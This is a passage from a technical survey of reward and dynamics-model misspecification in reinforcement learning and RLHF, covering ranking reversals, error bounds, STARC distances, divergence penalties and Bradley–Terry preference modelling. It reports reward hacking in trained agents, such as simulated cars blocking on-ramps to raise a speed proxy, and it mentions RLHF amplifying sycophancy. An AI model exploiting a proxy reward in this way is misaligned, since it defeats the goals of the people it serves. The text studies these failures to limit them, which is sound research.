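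The proof therefore has a gap, but the proposition is true. Every stationary policy is also a non-stationary policy in the paper's sense, so if the two models rank stationary policies differently, Theorem 1 gives a reversal. A model that ties all stationary policies is trivial on the larger set too, because that set's best and worst policies include stationary ones. If the models agree on all stationary policies, one can add the step number, up to some limit, to the state and repeat the gradient argument for this larger process. Raising the limit brings the larger process's policies as close as one likes to any time-dependent policy, because later rewards carry little weight.

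Memory also helps when an agent does not know which dynamics it faces, because the history contains evidence about them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies strategies that must work in several environments with the same states and actions. For some goals, a strategy with unlimited memory can achieve success probabilities that no strategy with finite memory can match.

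### Value equivalence

An older standard for dynamics models requires equal values instead of equal rankings. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this standard using the Bellman update. Given a policy and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update replaces v(s) with the expected reward in s plus γ times the expected v of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, relative to a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

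How strict this condition is depends on the set of functions. If the only function is a constant, every dynamics model with the right rewards satisfies the condition, including exploitable ones, because a constant has the same expected value under any dynamics. If the set contains every function and the policies include all the deterministic ones, only the true dynamics satisfy it. Between these extremes, each independent function adds one linear equation per state and action. With ten states, the transition probabilities for one state and action have nine degrees of freedom, and three independent, non-constant functions leave six.

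To guarantee correct rankings, the functions must include the true value function V of each policy being compared. Under the true dynamics, a policy's Bellman update leaves its V unchanged. If the update under the model also leaves V unchanged, V solves the model's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the policy has the same value in the model as in reality. If this holds for every policy in the set, the model preserves their ranking.

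Equal values are sufficient for a correct ranking but not necessary. The blended three-state model gives the wrong value at both ends of the dial and still ranks every setting correctly. Requiring value equivalence would rule out this model, even though it is good enough for choosing a setting. Equal values matter when a designer needs to know how much two options differ, for instance to decide whether a better policy is worth switching to.

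Value equivalence is attractive because it lets a model leave out whatever does not affect the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that the usual methods fit a model without regard to how it will be used, so effort may go into fitting irrelevant details. But value equivalence, like the absence of reversals, is relative to a set of policies. A model that matches the true values of a hundred policies may give the wrong value for the policy that an agent finds by planning inside it.

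## Limits on the size of a ranking error

On a policy set with volume, any non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true objective has strict reversals, many of them too small to matter. A designer can ignore a reversal that lowers the true objective by 0.005, like the one between the two imperfect copies of π10, but not one that lowers it by half of what the agent could achieve.

### Reversals larger than a tolerance

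*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes its own definition by adding a tolerance ε. The true dynamics T and a model T̂ are ε-exploitable if the policy set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T̂(π′) − J_T̂(π) > ε

Setting ε to 0 gives back the strict reversal. With a positive ε, the true dynamics and the model must rank the two options in opposite orders, each by a margin greater than ε.

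To limit the size of reversals, it is enough to limit how far the model can misjudge any single policy. Suppose the model's value for every policy is within B of the true value. Adding the two margins and regrouping gives

[J_T(π) − J_T̂(π)] + [J_T̂(π′) − J_T(π′)] ≤ 2B

The two margins in a reversal sum to at most 2B, so they cannot both exceed B. The true loss alone can approach 2B if the model is nearly indifferent between the two policies.

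### How far wrong dynamics can move a value

The standard result on B is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaces its bound with the smallest one that holds in every environment.

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error: the most probability that it puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. Now run the same policy under the true dynamics and under the model. Both runs start from the same distribution over states. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the probability that the two distributions have in common stays in common, so after t steps they still share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The expected rewards at step t can differ only because of the rest, and by no more than 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting and summing over all steps gives

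B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), this becomes

B = h(h − 1)δ / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

The original lemma has only the numerator, h(h − 1)δ. Its usual proof counts a new error of δ at every step, even after the two runs have separated, so the errors can add up to a probability above 1. For h = 100 and δ = 0.1, the original bound on the difference is 990, although no policy can earn more than 100. The new bound is 90.8. For very small errors the two bounds are nearly equal, and Lobel and Parr show that the original is the best possible linear approximation there.

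### The safe horizon

A designer who can tolerate reversals of size ε needs B to be at most ε. Setting B = ε gives a quadratic equation in h, and its positive root is what *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon is at most H, no policy set contains a reversal larger than ε on both sides. For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of up to 11, and a horizon of 100 requires an error of at most about 0.0001.

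An environment with two states shows that the limit cannot be raised. State 0 gives a reward of 1 per step, and state 1 gives none and has no exit. In state 0, action 0 is safe, while action 1 moves the agent to state 1 with probability δ. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, always taking action 0 has a true value of 11, and always taking action 1 has a true value of 10. Always taking action 0 is therefore better by exactly 1 in the environment and worse by exactly 1 in the model, and any longer horizon widens both gaps.

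A small change to this environment shows why the true loss can exceed the tolerance. Suppose action 0 never fails and action 1 fails 2% of the time, but the model has a failure rate of 1% for both. The error is still 0.01 for each action. Both policies are worth 10 in the model, so an agent planning with it has no reason to avoid action 1. Their true values are 11 and 9.17, so choosing action 1 loses 1.83, even though the horizon is safe for ε = 1.

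*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives the more memorable rule that a horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is always safe. It compares both limits with the largest reversals along the dial in its three-state environment, where the effective horizon is 10.

| Learned model | δ | Largest reversal on the dial | Exact limit | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended with 30% noise | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
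| Wrong direction near one end | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| Wrong direction throughout | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

The limits have to cover every policy, not only those on the dial. The blended model reverses policies A and B, which are off the dial, but only by a little over 0.1 on both sides, far below 5.58. The limits also assume the worst kind of environment, in which one mistake loses all later reward, whereas here the agent can always get back to the rewarding state. The model with the larger error δ has the smaller reversal, so δ is not a reliable way to tell which model is worse.

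Extending the safe horizon takes a lot of data. If a designer estimates a probability of 0.5 from n observations, the typical error is 0.5/√n. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 observations of each state and action, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes about 25 million. This hundredfold reduction in error makes the safe horizon roughly ten times as long but requires about 10,000 times as much data.

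### Tolerance as a share of the return

Part of this cost comes from keeping ε fixed. When the horizon is 11, a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return, but when it is 100, the same tolerance is only 1%. A designer may prefer to tolerate a fixed share c of the largest return, which is h. Replacing ε with ch in the condition B ≤ ε and cancelling h gives

(h − 1)δ ≤ c/(1 − c)

The left side, (h − 1)δ, is roughly the number of wrong moves the model makes per run, because a run has h − 1 moves on average and the model misplaces at most δ of the probability at each. For a tolerance of one eleventh, this number must be at most 0.1.

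| Model error δ | Longest horizon for ε = 1 | Longest horizon for c = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

With a tolerance set as a share, a horizon of 100 requires an error of about 0.001 and about 250,000 observations of each state and action, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Which tolerance is right depends on what the reward measures. If one unit of reward is one accident, the fixed tolerance applies, because a longer run does not make an extra accident more acceptable.

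Both versions can mislead when policies differ by much less than the rewards would allow. If the best and worst policies are only 0.5 apart, a guarantee against reversals larger than 1 rules out nothing.

### Errors in the reward

The matching bound for rewards is simpler because an error in the reward doesn't change the visit counts. If the proxy is never wrong by more than e for any state and action, each policy's value is wrong by at most e per step, or eh in total. So when the proxy reverses the order of two policies, the true gap and the proxy gap between them can't both exceed eh. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound on values and shows that switching to a policy the proxy rates at least as high loses at most 2eh. Both limits can be reached. A proxy that swaps the rewards of two actions worth 0 and e can reverse them with a gap of eh on both sides, and a proxy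 that assigns e to two actions with true rewards of 0 and 2e can lead to a loss of 2eh.

The bound for reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bound for dynamics errors at first grows with its square. A wrong reward changes the value by at most e at one step, but a wrong transition can affect every step that follows. At a horizon of 100, a reward error of 0.01 can change a policy's value by at most 1, while the same error in the dynamics can change it by almost 50. When both are wrong, Lobel and Parr's bound is h − h(1 − e)/[1 + (h − 1)δ]. For a horizon of 11 and errors of 0.01 in each, this is 1.1.

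The largest reward error can greatly exaggerate the danger, because some differences between rewards have no effect on the ranking. In the two-state example, adding 100, 200, −100 and 0 to the four rewards raises every policy's value by 100. The largest error is 200, so the bound allows reversals of up to 400, but none occur. The largest error can also understate the danger. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, even though the two rewards are close together if both are small.

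Removing differences that don't affect the ranking therefore tightens the bound. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 1, 1) and the proxy is (0, 3, 2, 1). The largest error is 1 and h is 2, so the loss is at most 4. The best choice of shaping for the proxy reduces the largest error to 1/3 and the bound on the loss to 4/3. Rescaling the proxy also leaves the ranking unchanged, and a factor of 7/8 makes its values span the same range as the true ones.

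| Policy | True value | Proxy value | Proxy × 7/8 | Difference from true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| π01 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| π11 | 3 | 3 | 2.625 | −0.375 |
| π10 | 4 | 5 | 4.375 | 0.375 |

In any reversal, the true loss plus the rescaled proxy's gain equals the gap between two entries in the last column, or between weighted averages of them. The largest gap is 0.75, so a switch that does not lower the proxy value can lose at most 0.75 in true value. An agent loses exactly that much by moving from π11 to an even mixture of π00 and π10, since π11 and the mixture both have a proxy value of 3.

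### STARC distances

Skalse and colleagues turn this procedure into a family of distances between rewards, called STARC (standardised reward comparison). A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version, so that rewards differing only by shaping or redistribution become identical.
2. Divide by the size of the result, which removes differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

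One way to standardise a reward is to pick any fixed policy and compute V(s), the value of following it from state s. The standard reward for an action is then the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state, minus V of the current state. This is how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the policy from the start. If the fixed policy picks each action half the time, the true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) becomes (−1.375, 1.375, 0.125, −0.125) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) becomes (−1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5). After scaling both to length 1, they are 0.23 apart, on a scale from 0 for rewards with the same ranking to 2 for a reward and its negative.

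The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all stationary policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance bounds the largest loss in true value an agent can suffer by switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high as its current one. As a share of the range in true value from the worst policy to the best, this loss is at least L times the distance and at most U times the distance. In the example, it is 0.75 out of a range of 3.5, or 21%. The constants L and U depend on the environment and the chosen distance, so a small distance is reassuring only if one knows roughly how large U is.

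Two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, remove shaping but not redistribution. EPIC can be positive for two rewards that rank policies identically under any dynamics. Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built in the same way. A different measure of length raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The test counted only losses between optimal policies, so it does not show how well the distances predict losses when training stops early.

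In large environments, the distance between two rewards has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates put the five test rewards in a sensible order, but they were too inaccurate to use in the bound.

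### Why a low average error is not enough

All these bounds use the largest error or compare rewards over the whole environment. People who train a reward on data usually know only its average error on similar data. Skalse and colleagues point out that optimising the reward moves the agent away from such data.

A proxy with a small average error can still cause a loss as large as the environment allows. Suppose a proxy is exact except for one action that makes up 0.1% of the training data. That action is truly worth 0, but the proxy gives it 1, and every other action is worth 0.5. The proxy's average error on the training data is 0.001. If an agent can repeat the action indefinitely, training on the proxy will teach it to do so, and the true value it earns over 100 steps will fall from about 50 to 0.

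The missing quantity is how much more often the trained policy takes an action than the data did. If the average error is a, and no action in any state takes up more than C times its share in the data, the policy's value is wrong by at most

h × a × C

In the example, C is 1,000 and the bound is 100. A low average error guarantees a small loss if it is low enough compared with the share of the rarest behaviour in the data. When every combination of state and action makes up at least a share p of the data, C can't exceed 1/p. But in an environment with millions of states, p is so small that the required accuracy is unachievable.

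### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues, who ask only that a proxy correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, limit the harm by how far training departs from that behaviour. Let r > 0 be the correlation, g a policy's gain in true value over the base policy and ĝ its gain in proxy value. Both gains are averages per step, in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. Then

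g ≥ [ĝ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Here χ² measures how far the policy's visits have moved. With μ and μ₀ for the shares of time that the trained and base policies spend on each state and action,

χ² = Σ over (s, a) of [μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)]² / μ₀(s, a)

The proof uses rewards measured in standard deviations from their means under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Training can raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by shifting visits toward places where the remainder is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of size χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

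For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the first 0.6 of the proxy gain could be spurious. A proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, while a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees no improvement. The base policy has a guaranteed gain of 0, so the policy that maximises the guaranteed gain is never worse than the base policy, though it may be no better. For every r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above 0. The bound compares each policy only with the base policy, so the proxy can still misrank two policies that both beat it.

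### Visits or actions, χ² or KL

Developers who train language models on learned rewards usually penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained and base policies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for changing both the type of divergence and the quantities it compares.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in where an agent spends its time. In one construction, an agent starts almost always in a good state and leaves it permanently for a bad one with probability 1 − γ per step. With γ = 0.99, that probability is 1%, and the agent spends half its discounted time in the good state. Raising the probability to 2% cuts that share to a third, yet the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities is only about 0.004. If a proxy gives the bad state a higher reward than the good one, this change increases the proxy reward, and the proxy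 can still correlate with the true reward because of other states. A stronger penalty on the divergence also fails once γ is close enough to 1. The paper proves that, for any correlation below 1, no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities can rule out such a loss in every environment.

The reason to use χ² rather than KL is rare behaviour. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between how often a policy does something and how often the base policy does it, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the proxy's remainder is 1,000 standard deviations in a situation that the base policy meets one time in a million, and close to 0 elsewhere. Its variance under the base policy is then about 1. A policy that spends 1% of its time in that situation raises the average remainder by 10. The KL divergence is about 0.08, which looks harmless, but χ² is about 100, and its square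 root matches the proxy's error of 10.

For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, penalising visits is equivalent to penalising actions, because its responses do not affect which prompts come next. Only the choice between χ² and KL matters in that case. The distinction between visits and actions becomes important for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### The experiments

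Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the ratio of their visit counts. They tested the penalties in five environments, each with a plausible but flawed proxy. In a traffic simulator where the proxy rewards average speed instead of shorter commutes, automated cars trained without a penalty learn to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic moves freely. In the chatbot test, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

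The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
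| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

The evidence for penalising visits is strongest in glucose control, where penalties on visits recover most of the possible improvement and penalties on actions do slightly worse than the base policy. The evidence for preferring χ² to KL is weaker. In the chatbot test, χ² beat KL by 0.13, but the KL runs have a standard deviation of 0.27. When the penalty counts only visits to states and ignores actions, KL did better than χ² on pandemic policy, and χ² barely beat the base policy in traffic.

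Each figure also uses whichever of several penalty strengths did best on the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy can't choose the strength that way. The theory recommends a strength equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), but estimating r requires some measurements of the true reward on the base policy's behaviour.

### Ranks, units and ranges

These measures make different demands on the numbers that describe value.

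| Measure | Changes to either side that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Strict reversal | any strictly increasing function of the values |
| Reversal larger than ε | adding a constant to the values |
| Loss as a share of the range | adding a constant to the values, or rescaling them |
| STARC distance | shaping, redistribution or rescaling of the reward |
| Correlation under a base policy | adding a constant to the reward, or rescaling it |

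Strict reversals can be identified from ranks alone. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also uses only ranks, so it counts a trivial mistake and a disastrous one equally. A tolerance ε on the size of a reversal needs a unit, because doubling all the rewards doubles the size of every reversal. Expressing the tolerance as a share of the reward range removes the dependence on a unit and requires only an interval scale.

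The correlation in the last row uses an interval scale for the rewards of single steps, which are less closely tied to the ranking of policies than the values are. In the two-state example, the proxy (−2, −1, 3, 1) is a shaped copy of the true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) and ranks every policy correctly. But if the base policy picks each action half the time, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is −0.03, so it does not qualify as a correlated proxy.

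Standardising both rewards first, as STARC does, removes this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound still applies, because standardising shifts every policy's value equally. For the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), standardising raises the correlation from 0.92 to 0.97 and lowers the recommended penalty strength from 0.43 to 0.26, so training can move further from the base policy for the same penalty.

A designer who can only rank policies can still measure the size of a reversal if mixtures of policies are available. Comparing π11 with mixtures of the best and worst policies places it 71% of the way from worst to best under the true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) and 50% under the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). The proxy can lose at most the difference, which is 21 percentage points of the range.

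## What human comparisons teach a reward model

A reward model for a chatbot usually learns from people who read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Their choices contain no numbers, but training averages the model's numerical scores over responses and prompts. The kind of scale the choices support determines how far we can trust the resulting ranking of policies.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, each prompt is a state, each response is an action, and the run ends after one step. A policy's value is its average expected reward across prompts, weighted by how common each prompt is.

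### Comparisons without noise

If an annotator compares every pair of responses to a prompt without error, the comparisons rank the responses. Any strictly increasing function of the true rewards fits that ranking equally well, and the function can differ from prompt to prompt.

Comparisons of longer runs can reveal more about the reward than comparisons of single responses, because a run can add up several rewards. One can then compare two small rewards with a large one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that in some environments, noise-free comparisons of runs determine the reward up to a positive factor. In others, any increasing change to the rewards that keeps zero at zero leaves all the comparisons the same.

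Ranking runs is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because averages of ordinal scores are meaningless. Comparisons of lotteries over runs, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, determine the value of each run up to a choice of zero and unit.

People rarely compare lotteries explicitly, but they may do so implicitly. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) assume that a person comparing two unfinished runs imagines how each will continue and prefers the better lottery of futures. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning may prefer a game in which the opponent has just lost their queen. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model each choice with a reward for the steps shown plus an estimate of what will follow. They prove that if such a model reproduces a person's ranking of all unfinished runs, its reward part ranks lotteries over infinite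 runs correctly, even if the person's expectations are wrong. The proof requires that the person expects early steps to have no lasting effect on where the run spends its time. It also requires comparisons between runs of every length, such as ten repeats of one step against seven of another.

### From choice frequencies to reward gaps

Real annotators disagree, and their disagreement can provide the missing information about intervals. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which sports statisticians use to rank teams from match results. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind its use for reward models. Each annotator judges a response by its true reward r plus a personal error b, and so chooses A over B when

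r(A) − r(B) > b(B) − b(A)

If the difference between the errors follows the standard logistic distribution, the share p of annotators who choose A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^[r(A) − r(B)], and taking logarithms gives

log[p / (1 − p)] = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds of the choice therefore equal the reward gap. If 73% of annotators choose A, the gap is about 1, and if 95% do, it is about 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, but that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

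Gaps are hardest to measure where people nearly agree. If 99% of judgments favor one response, the gap is 4.6, and if 99.9% do, it is 6.9, but telling those shares apart takes hundreds of judgments of the same pair. A public leaderboard of chatbots can collect that many, and Sun and colleagues cite one that compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times per chatbot on average. In the data for a reward model, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so the model has to estimate the share from choices between similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated gaps converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the reward varies smoothly and the logistic assumption holds.

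### A different link fits the same choices

The link is the function that turns a reward gap into a choice frequency. The choices do not require it to be logistic. If the errors follow a normal distribution, for example, the link is the cumulative normal curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in 1927.

Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt many times.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Gap with the logistic link | Gap with another link |
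|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 95% | 3 | 2 |
| A and C | 98% | 4 | 3 |

In both columns of gaps, the first two add up to the third, as they must. The second link can be any increasing curve that passes through 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 95% at 2 and 98% at 3, with mirror-image values for negative gaps. Both links fit the choices exactly, but B is 75% of the way from C to A under the logistic link and 67% under the second, so they rank some policies differently. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and C otherwise is worse than always giving B under the logistic link, but better under the second.

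Both links put the reward gaps in the same order, and that order determines an interval scale if the set of responses is rich enough. For example, if people choose A over M as often as they choose M over C, then M's reward is midway between those of A and C under every increasing link. With enough responses and enough judgments of each pair, one could estimate the link along with the rewards. This argument assumes that the same link applies to every comparison, including those on different prompts.

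Assuming the wrong link can hurt performance in practice. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes an experiment in which simulated choices followed a linear link but most of the algorithms assumed a logistic one. The performance of most of those algorithms dropped significantly. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids the assumption by training the policy directly while leaving the link unknown.

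The logistic link can be tested, because it requires log-odds to add up in the same way as reward gaps. If only 90% of people had chosen A over C in the table, no rewards would fit all three shares. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting rewards then depend on which pairs the annotators happened to see. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four responses, split into two pairs, for which a measure based on the true log-odds favours one pair but the fitted rewards favour the other on average. If majority preferences run in a cycle, as they can when annotators differ, no increasing link fits them.

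### Three prompts

Comparisons within a prompt also do not show how much one prompt matters relative to another. For example, suppose three equally common prompts each have a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0, and a proxy scores the bad answers 0 and the good answers 3, 1 and 1. The proxy scores the better answer higher on every prompt, so its accuracy on these comparisons is 100%.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
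|---|---|---|
| Good answer to the first prompt only | 1/3 | 1 |
| Good answers to the other two only | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The proxy still ranks these two policies in the wrong order. The prompts are like the rooms in the cleaning robot example. A gap of up to 2 on the first prompt would therefore be harmless if the chatbot always gave the same answer to a given prompt, but only a gap of exactly 1 is harmless if it can vary its answers with any probability.

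Accurate annotators could produce such a proxy. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale q:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]/q)

Annotators' choices determine only the gap divided by the noise level q. If the first prompt is easy to judge, with q = 1/3, then 95% of annotators choose the good answer. If q = 1 on the other two prompts, 73% do. The standard model assumes the same noise on every prompt, so it estimates gaps of 3, 1 and 1. The true gap is 1 on all three, and the first prompt appears more important only because it is easier to judge.

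An offset, by contrast, does no harm. If the proxy adds 10 to both answers to the first prompt, every policy gains 10/3, because every policy has to answer that prompt somehow. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two rewards rank all chatbot policies identically exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The offset b can vary by prompt, but the factor a must be the same for all prompts. The offset is the one-step form of reward shaping.

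The factor also matters when training penalises departures from a base policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying a prompt's rewards by a factor has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty on that prompt by that factor. Suppose the base policy gives the good answer half the time on each of the three prompts, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training on the proxy then raises the probability of the good answer to 95% on the first prompt and 73% on the others, for a true value of 0.805. Spreading the same total divergence evenly would raise it to 83% on every prompt, for a true value of 0.833. The loss in this example is small, and there would be none without a penalty or other limit on the policy, because training could then reach the good answer on all three prompts.

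### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. They write that any strictly increasing function of the true reward is good enough for sampling-based optimisation and for contextual bandits, in which an agent picks one action in each situation. Best-of-n, the best-known sampling method, draws n responses from a chatbot and returns the one with the highest score. It uses only the order of the scores, so it returns the same response with any proxy that has the correct order.

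The argument can be extended to some rankings of whole policies. Number the responses to a prompt from worst to best, and write the expected score of a policy as

lowest score + Σ over k ≥ 2 of (score k − score k−1) × P(response k or better)

A proxy that orders responses correctly can have gaps of any positive size between neighbouring scores. If, on every prompt, one policy is at least as likely as another to reach each level of quality, every such proxy ranks it at least as high. If it is less likely to reach some level on some prompt, a proxy with a large enough gap at that level on that prompt ranks it lower.

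Order-only reward models therefore rank policies correctly when, on every prompt, each policy is at least as likely as the one below it to reach any given level of quality. This holds for best-of-n as n increases, and for policies that always give the same answer to each prompt and differ on only one prompt. The order is also enough to find the best policy when training can improve the response to each prompt separately. It is not enough to compare policies when one does better on some prompts and worse on others, as in the three-prompt example, or when one reliably gives a middling response and another sometimes gives a better one and sometimes a worse one.

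Sun and colleagues also have annotators compare responses to different prompts, and their condition requires the correct order across prompts too. This stricter condition would rule out the proxy with gaps of 3, 1 and 1 if the annotators recognised that the three good answers are equally valuable, but it still does not guarantee the ranking of policies. If the good answers are truly worth 1, 0.6 and 0.6, a proxy that scores them 3, 1 and 1 has every response in the right order. Yet it gives a higher total score to a policy that answers only the first prompt well than to one that answers only the other two well (3 against 2), even though the second policy has the higher true reward (1.2 against 1).

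Sun and colleagues' experiments fit the case in which a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. In more than 12,000 runs, they used existing reward models in place of human annotators and compared Bradley–Terry models with simple classifiers that predict whether a response won its comparison. The classifiers generally did better and were less sensitive to wrong labels, although Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. They judged every reward model by best-of-n, partly because training a separate chatbot for each run would have cost too much, so the results are good evidence about choosing among sampled responses but weaker evidence about training a chatbot with the reward model.

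### Asking how much better a response is

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best available chatbot from ordinal comparisons of responses, however many it has. Their proof needs only two chatbots that differ on two prompts, with each chatbot better on one of them. Two developers rank the responses to each prompt identically, so they produce the same data. But they disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different chatbots. Given the same data, the algorithm must make the same choice for both developers, which is wrong for one of them.

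The theorem assumes that comparisons are noise-free. Bradley–Terry methods are an attempt to avoid its result by drawing extra information from the noise, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the frequency of a choice shows how important it is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison, though the second matters far more. Comparing whole chatbots would also avoid the result, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one such comparison could take a person weeks.

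They instead asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Anthropic's published preference data and Chatbot Arena, and reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which sets how much weight each person gets. On a small set that several labellers judged, agreement was about 67%.

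Whitfill and Slocum treat the distribution of these amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This inference is doubtful because the model requires logistic errors in judging a given pair, but the spread of amounts across pairs also depends on which pairs are in the data.

Their three experiments compare direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a version that fits the stated amounts. DPO trains a chatbot on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, but without a separate reward model. In the first experiment, which is close to the three-prompt example, two policies differed on three prompts, and each method was used to set the mix of the two policies. The version with amounts put more weight on a policy the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for DPO. The methods disagreed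 in only 48 cases, so comparisons alone were usually enough.

In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied either exact reward gaps or only their signs. Training on the gaps gave a 50% higher mean reward than training on the signs, though human labels would be much noisier. The third experiment used the human data to train a chatbot with seven billion parameters.

| Measure | DPO | With amounts |
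|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes while weighted accuracy rises, as one would expect if the amounts shift training towards the prompts that matter more. But both methods rank responses barely better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment, so the first experiment is stronger evidence.

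### Separating importance from noise

Many datasets already record whether a preference is slight or strong. Khorasani and colleagues examine whether such labels can separate a prompt's noise scale q from its reward gaps. They turn each label into a margin m, in reward units, and give each comparison the score (reward gap − m)/q. They prove under what conditions these scores determine q.

Suppose the three pairs among responses A, B and C have margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves

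(3 − 1 − 1)/q = 1/q

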